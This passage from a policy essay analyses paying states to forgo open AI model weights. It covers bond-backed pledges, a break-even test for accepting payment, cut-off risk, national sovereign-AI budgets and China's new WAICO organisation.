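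The payers could use money from outside their aid budgets. Many governments are cutting aid partly to spend more on defence, and NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise defence and related security spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. A payment that kept strong hacking tools off public websites might qualify as security spending, especially if most of it went to China or France, which few people regard as aid recipients. Legislators might still object to financing a rival, but the payment would not compete for money with vaccines and famine relief.

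### Turning long pledges into cash

A state that distrusts future budgets could ask the payers to borrow the money now. Vaccine programmes have been funded this way since 2006 through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm). Governments including the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Norway signed legally binding pledges to pay it fixed sums, typically over 10 to 20 years. IFFIm sells bonds backed by those pledges, gives the proceeds to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and repays investors as the governments' payments arrive. Its first bond raised $1 billion in November 2006.

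Suppose governments pledged $100 million a year for 20 years, $2 billion in all. At an interest rate of 4%, those payments would be worth $1.36 billion today. A cautious borrower would raise perhaps 70% of that, so that one late donor could not cause a default, and would have about $950 million to spend at once. Most of the remaining pledges would go on interest and the safety margin.

The bonds make the promise harder to break. A government that cancels a voluntary grant disappoints the recipient government, but cancelling a pledge behind a bond would also break a contract that investors were counting on and might raise the donor's own borrowing costs. Ecuador never had this protection, because its donors had signed few commitments that anyone could borrow against.

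Payments for non-release would need one change to the design, because they have to come in instalments. Gavi spends the money soon after the bonds sell, since vaccines do the most good when children receive them early. Payers for non-release could instead put the bond proceeds in escrow and hand over a part after each year without a prohibited release. Investors would not buy the bonds if their repayment depended on whether Moonshot published a model, so the non-release condition would apply to the escrow account and not to the governments' pledges.

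The extra cost would be modest. If a bond raised $1 billion at 4% and the escrow account earned 3.5%, the payers would lose half a percentage point a year on the money not yet paid out. If they paid the state $100 million at the end of each year, the average balance would be $550 million and the loss about $2.75 million a year, or $28 million over ten years. In return, the state would know that the full sum had already been raised, and the payers could recover the balance if the state broke the agreement in the fourth year.

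The United States is the government most likely to want limits on Chinese open models, but it has never joined IFFIm, and Congress's habit of funding foreign programmes year by year would make a 20-year pledge difficult. European governments and Japan could sign without the United States, but their money would also protect American hospitals. Bonds can also only bring forward money that governments have already agreed to pay, and no government has yet signed a pledge to pay another for holding back model weights.

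## Compare the payment with the value of sovereign control

Binding pledges and borrowed cash can make a payment more certain, but a state should still refuse if the payment is worth less than what it gives up. Part of that loss is financial, such as what a hospital saves by running a free model. The rest is sovereign control, the ability to run, inspect and change AI without anyone's permission, which has no market price. An inequality can at least put both losses in the same calculation.

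### A test for accepting an offer

A state that cares only about the average outcome should accept if

q·P + A ≥ G + d·L

P is the payment on offer and q is the chance that it arrives. A is the value of any access to AI that replaces the open models, minus what the state pays for it. G is the direct gain the state expected from future open weights. For a relying state this is mostly cheaper AI, and for a releasing state it is mostly the users and influence its developers would win abroad. The last term covers the danger of depending on someone else's models, where d is the chance that the supplier cuts the state off and L is the loss if that happens. All the sums must cover the same period, which is five years here.

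Suppose a government expects $0.5 billion of direct gains from open weights. If it switched to closed models, it would have a 10% chance of losing access to them. Losing access would cost $20 billion, because tax offices, hospitals and firms would have organised their work around the models. Its expected loss from switching is therefore $0.5 billion plus 10% of $20 billion, or $2.5 billion. The payers offer no subsidised access, so A is zero. If the government thinks there is a 50% chance that they will keep their promise to pay, it should ask for at least $5 billion, or $1 billion a year for five years.

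| What changes | Smallest payment worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 billion |
| q rises to 90% | $2.8 billion |
| q falls to 25% | $10 billion |
| d falls to 2% | $1.8 billion |
| d rises to 30% | $13 billion |
| A rises to $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
| A rises to $2.5 billion | Nothing |

The less reliable the payers seem, the more they have to promise, since halving q doubles the price. The government could accept a promise of $2.6 billion from payers as reliable as the IAEA's members, who paid 95% of their target in 2024. Payers as unreliable as Ecuador's donors, who sent about 0.4% of what the country asked for, would have to promise more than $600 billion.

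In the invented case, the danger of a cut-off accounts for four-fifths of the price. Even if the payers replaced every dollar of direct gain with subsidised access, the government would still want $4 billion to cover that danger.

The test uses averages, but a finance ministry should be more cautious. A quarrel that led the supplier to withdraw its models would probably stop the payments too. If every cut-off came with a default, a government that accepted a promise of $5 billion would have a 50% chance of coming out $4.5 billion ahead, a 40% chance of losing $0.5 billion and a 10% chance of losing $20.5 billion. The average outcome is zero, but few finance ministers would take the deal. If the government counted the cut-off loss twice to allow for this risk, the lowest promise it would accept would be $9 billion.

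The test also produces very different results for the two kinds of state. China's own laboratories would go on serving Chinese users after they stopped publishing weights, so d is close to zero for China and its price depends almost entirely on G. If China valued the foreign reach of its models at $10 billion over five years and put the chance of being paid at 50%, it would want $20 billion. For a relying state with no strong developers, G may be small, and most of the price comes from d and L.

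### How likely a cut-off is

Some states already lack access to the leading American AI services. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 OpenAI excluded seven UN members from ChatGPT, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela, and Anthropic excluded nine from Claude. Subsidised access to those services is worth nothing to a government whose citizens cannot open an account.

Friendly states face a smaller risk, but the order that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 affected them too. One incident in a few years is weak evidence for any particular d. It is also little help in estimating L, because customers could move to another company's model. A loss as large as $20 billion would require several suppliers to withdraw at once, which is most likely if they are all in the same country and its government orders them to.

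Open weights carry some risk too, because the foreign laboratories that publish them may stop. Strictly, d should therefore be the increase in risk from giving up openness. If the government in the example already estimated a 4% chance of a comparable loss, the deal would add six percentage points, and the government could accept $3.4 billion.

### What governments spend on control

Nobody has asked a government for its value of L, but many governments spend public money on national models and computing, partly to avoid depending on foreigners. They announce much larger sums than they spend.

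| Country | Announced | Closer to public money committed or spent |
|---|---|---|
| China | A state-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), set up in January 2025 | Registered capital, which investors pay in over time and the fund uses to buy shares |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget, three times the 2025 figure | One year's budget, covering robots and industrial projects as well as models |
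| France | €109 billion of AI investment, announced in February 2025 | Roughly €2.5 billion of state money for the national AI strategy |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years for computing in 2024, then C$926 million in 2025 | C$800 million of the second sum came from money the government had already set aside |
| India | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years, approved in 2024 | About 9.7 billion rupees ($110 million) in revised estimates for the first two years |

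Most of the French total was to come from private and foreign investors, including a large contribution from the United Arab Emirates. A data centre owned by a foreign fund may create jobs in France without giving the French government much control. Canada's second announcement contained only about C$126 million of new money.

India is the closest of the five to a typical relying state. Its income per person is less than a tenth of France's, and much of its programme subsidises chips that local firms can use to run and adapt models. Sarvam, a start-up the government chose to build a national model, published a model in 2025 adapted from one of Mistral's, and later trained its own from scratch. If strong open releases ended, firms like Sarvam would have to start from older weights or pay for their own training.

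The Indian budget allows a rough estimate of L. If the government believed its programme would reduce the five-year chance of a cut-off from 10% to 5%, spending $1.2 billion would make sense only if the loss were at least $24 billion. If L is $24 billion and the other numbers stay as in the invented case, the payment would have to be $5.8 billion to pass the test. But at the pace of the first two years, India would spend about $275 million in five years, which would imply a loss of $5.5 billion and a payment of $2.1 billion.

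Both figures could overstate or understate what control is worth to India. The programme also supports research and start-ups, which India would want even if it trusted every foreign supplier, so part of the money isn't for control. But slow spending may reflect slow purchasing more than weak interest. Still, $2.1 billion is more than 60 times the roughly $33 million that each vulnerable country might get from the UN's fund.

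South Korea's AI budget is about $135 per resident for one year, while India's is less than a dollar per resident over five years. The comparison overstates the difference in motive, since rich countries spend more on most things. It is also weak evidence of how much Seoul would want in return for giving up open release. The government pays companies to train national models, and some of those companies publish the weights. If they stopped publishing, the government could keep its own copies and lose very little control. A large sovereign AI budget therefore suggests that a state fears depending on others, and a state that can train its own models has much less reason for that fear.

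### Why cash replaces growth more easily than independence

Cash is a suitable payment for a state that wants growth. If a ministry of agriculture used a free model to diagnose crop disease, and the best replacement costs $20 million a year, a payment of that amount would leave the ministry about as well off as before. It may even gain, since closed models are usually stronger.

The other two motives for sharing AI's benefits, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage, are harder to satisfy with money. A bigger budget does not restore a ministry's ability to inspect a model or keep using it against the supplier's wishes. A government competing for influence cares about its position relative to others. A payment of $10 billion might cover China's commercial losses in full, but developers in Jakarta or Nairobi would still move from Chinese models to American ones.

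The money can even reduce a country's independence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider might forbid recipients to develop competing models, or require them to use only its cloud computing. Either condition would weaken the local industry that the government hoped to build.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" may itself resemble dependency. They say that countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America want control over AI as well as its gains, and that past arrangements have rarely changed who holds power. For example, poorer countries supply genetic samples to foreign researchers but seldom receive a fair share of the resulting products, such as vaccines. Like states that would trade open release for a share of AI gains, these countries gave up something valuable in return for later benefits. The essay discusses this example only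 briefly and gives no figures.

### Buying control itself

A payer could offer a state less money if it also provided AI that the state controls. Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere already sell models that run on a customer's own machines. A government could receive a licensed copy of a strong closed model, store it in a secure national data centre, and keep using it if relations with the supplier broke down.

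In the invented case, subsidised hosted access worth $0.5 billion reduced the smallest acceptable payment to $4 billion. If a licensed copy provided the same access, the state would lose only later versions and technical support in a cut-off. That might reduce L from $20 billion to $5 billion, and the smallest acceptable payment would fall to $1 billion. The copy would save the payers up to $3 billion in cash.

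The main drawback for the payers is weaker security. Every government that holds a copy is another target for thieves, and one stolen copy posted online does the same damage as an open release. Payers would be reluctant to give copies of their most dangerous models to dozens of states whose security varies widely. They could keep the strongest hacking abilities out of the licensed version, which would make it less useful for defence but still adequate for most public services.

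Dennis and colleagues also cite work suggesting that transfers of AI technology can make a race worse. A lagging state that might have stayed out because it had no real chance of catching up may decide it can compete once it receives advanced technology. Transferring weights to a state that already trains large models would carry this risk, but the risk would matter much less for a country with few chips and specialists.

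A state could use its payment to gain control more slowly, through training programmes and national computing. It could then train a model for its own use without breaking a promise not to publish. At $1 billion a year it could afford a capable model, though probably one well behind the best. The payers would be financing a state that could later release its own models, so they would want the promise to outlast the payments.

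### Depending on the payer

A relying state depends on foreign laboratories to keep publishing models, but it can keep every model it has. If it accepts cash for the end of open releases, it will depend on a closed company for its AI and on a government or fund for the money to pay for it. If the company and the payer are both American, a single decision in Washington could cut off both the AI and the money.

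The state's bargaining position would also weaken over time. In the first year, ministries and local firms still know how to run their own models. By the fourth, they have moved their work to hosted systems and some of the specialists have left. If returning to self-run models would cost $2 billion, the payer could withhold almost $2 billion of the remaining payments before it made sense for the state to leave. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment that is useful only within the relationship and the other then demands better terms.

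Dennis and colleagues make the related point that if a commitment is broken, a country that had planned around the promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had offered them. A relying state therefore has reason to ask for most of the money early and to spend some of it on keeping a team that can run models independently. The payers will want to pay late, to protect themselves against a breach. However, a relying state has no model to release, so the payers lose less by paying it early than by paying China or France early.

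### When states accept less autonomy

Such a deal is still possible, because governments give up autonomy for benefits quite often. Dennis and colleagues note that bargains linking benefits to cooperation have succeeded in other fields. Countries that adopted the euro gave up control of their own interest rates, and most NATO members rely on American nuclear weapons for part of their defence.

The closest parallel to paying states to give up open release may be the agreements between the United States and the Pacific states of the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau. The agreements let the United States keep other countries' armed forces out of the three states' territory. In return, the United States defends the three states and lets their citizens live and work in the US. Congress also approved about $7.1 billion for them in 2024, spread over 20 years, or roughly $2,000 a year for each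 resident. The three states could not have defended themselves at any realistic cost, and they can end the agreements.

Offering the same terms to larger countries would cost too much. At $2,000 per person, paying Vietnam, which has 100 million people, would cost $200 billion a year. Small states that already expect to use foreign AI are much more likely to accept an affordable offer, but their consent does little to limit open release.

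Euro members also received a vote, which a payment for non-release would not provide. Each national central bank has a seat on the council that sets interest rates. A government might accept a hosted model more readily if it had a say in the rules for withdrawing it. The payers could promise, for example, that no country may order a cut-off without the agreement of several others. In the invented case, a rule that reduced d from 10% to 2% would be worth $3.2 billion to the payers and cost them almost nothing in cash, but it would limit their freedom to withdraw the model.

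Ukraine's experience shows the risk of giving up a strong position for assurances. In 1994 it agreed to transfer the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Ukraine never had full operational control of the warheads, so it may have given up less than it seems, but governments considering trading a technology for a promise will remember the case.

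States can most easily trade away autonomy where they have little to lose. The United States shares data on satellite positions with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions. China risks little by accepting the warnings, because its satellites would still work without them. A state could similarly accept a hosted model for translating tourist leaflets, but it would be reckless to do so for the system that runs its tax collection. A sensible agreement would therefore let the state keep control of a few critical uses and accept hosted models for the rest.

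Bargaining power also matters. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its market size to demand both access to leading systems and the means to develop its own. India was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote in 2025. A country whose business suppliers want to keep can insist on local copies and long contracts, but a small country with few paying customers cannot.

### The rival offer from Beijing

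States that dislike an American or European offer have an alternative. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members.

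Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, China counted 38 founding members. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union had joined.

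The World AI Cooperation Organisation is still being set up. China's legislature approved its founding agreement on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify and would push to get the organisation running (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November (Клерк.ру, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*).

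Сытник's *Интеллектуальное большинство* describes the organisation's terms. Any state may join, and it deals only with civilian uses of AI. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority, or 26 votes if all 38 founders take part. Members pay yearly dues, and the council may accept voluntary money from governments, companies and individuals. The agreement doesn't limit how much one donor may give or require a public register of donations. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

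WAICO does not pay states to join, and a poor country has no enforceable claim to any particular sum. WAICO's attraction is practical help. The foreign ministry promises to focus on building capacity in developing countries, and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists support for open-source AI and common technical standards among the organisation's main functions. The models are free to everyone, including states that never join.

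The Chinese offer is especially strong for countries that American companies exclude. Of the nine UN members where Claude was unavailable in early 2025, at least five are founders of WAICO: China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Venezuela.

Other governments are trying to keep both options. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, in June 2026, and then became a founder of WAICO. Сытник, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states in both Pax Silica and WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning is still a draft, but if Washington enforced such a rule, states would have to compare the full value of each side.

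That choice would raise the payment a state needs to give up open release. Suppose the government in the invented case expected $1 billion of training, joint projects and cheap computing from WAICO, and would lose it by siding with the payers. Its smallest acceptable payment would rise from $5 billion to $7 billion, because a promise with a 50% chance of paying out must grow by two dollars to cover each extra dollar lost. Better Chinese models have the same effect by increasing G. The American government's last comparable offer that Dennis and colleagues record was a 2024 pledge of $100 million for AI capacity in developing countries as a whole.

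Relying on Chinese open models also carries risks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that an institution that spreads models can also ration them, and reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. Even rich countries depend on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government money and became Japan's largest model in March 2026, is adapted from DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is adapted from Qwen. Both countries can keep using these models, but they cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba release the next version.

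The payers could use this argument to offer less. If the invented government came to believe there was a 5% chance that Chinese releases would stop, at a similar cost to itself, the extra risk of accepting closed models would be five percentage points, and it could settle for $3 billion. But the payers' own policy would be to end Chinese releases. A government that heard American officials warn that Chinese openness was unreliable while they offered Beijing money to end it would probably conclude that it should build up its own capacity.

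The new organisation also gives China itself more to lose by accepting payment. Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's yearly AI conference for the first time in July 2026, and The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that he committed Beijing to open-source models and to providing AI as an "international public good". If he then accepted money from Western governments to withhold the strongest models, he would break that promise in front of dozens of governments that had just joined a Chinese organisation. He could limit the damage by agreeing to hold back only models with dangerous hacking or biological skills and continuing to publish the rest through WAICO. Beijing would lose less influence this way than under a limit on general ability, and most relying states would keep the models they use now.
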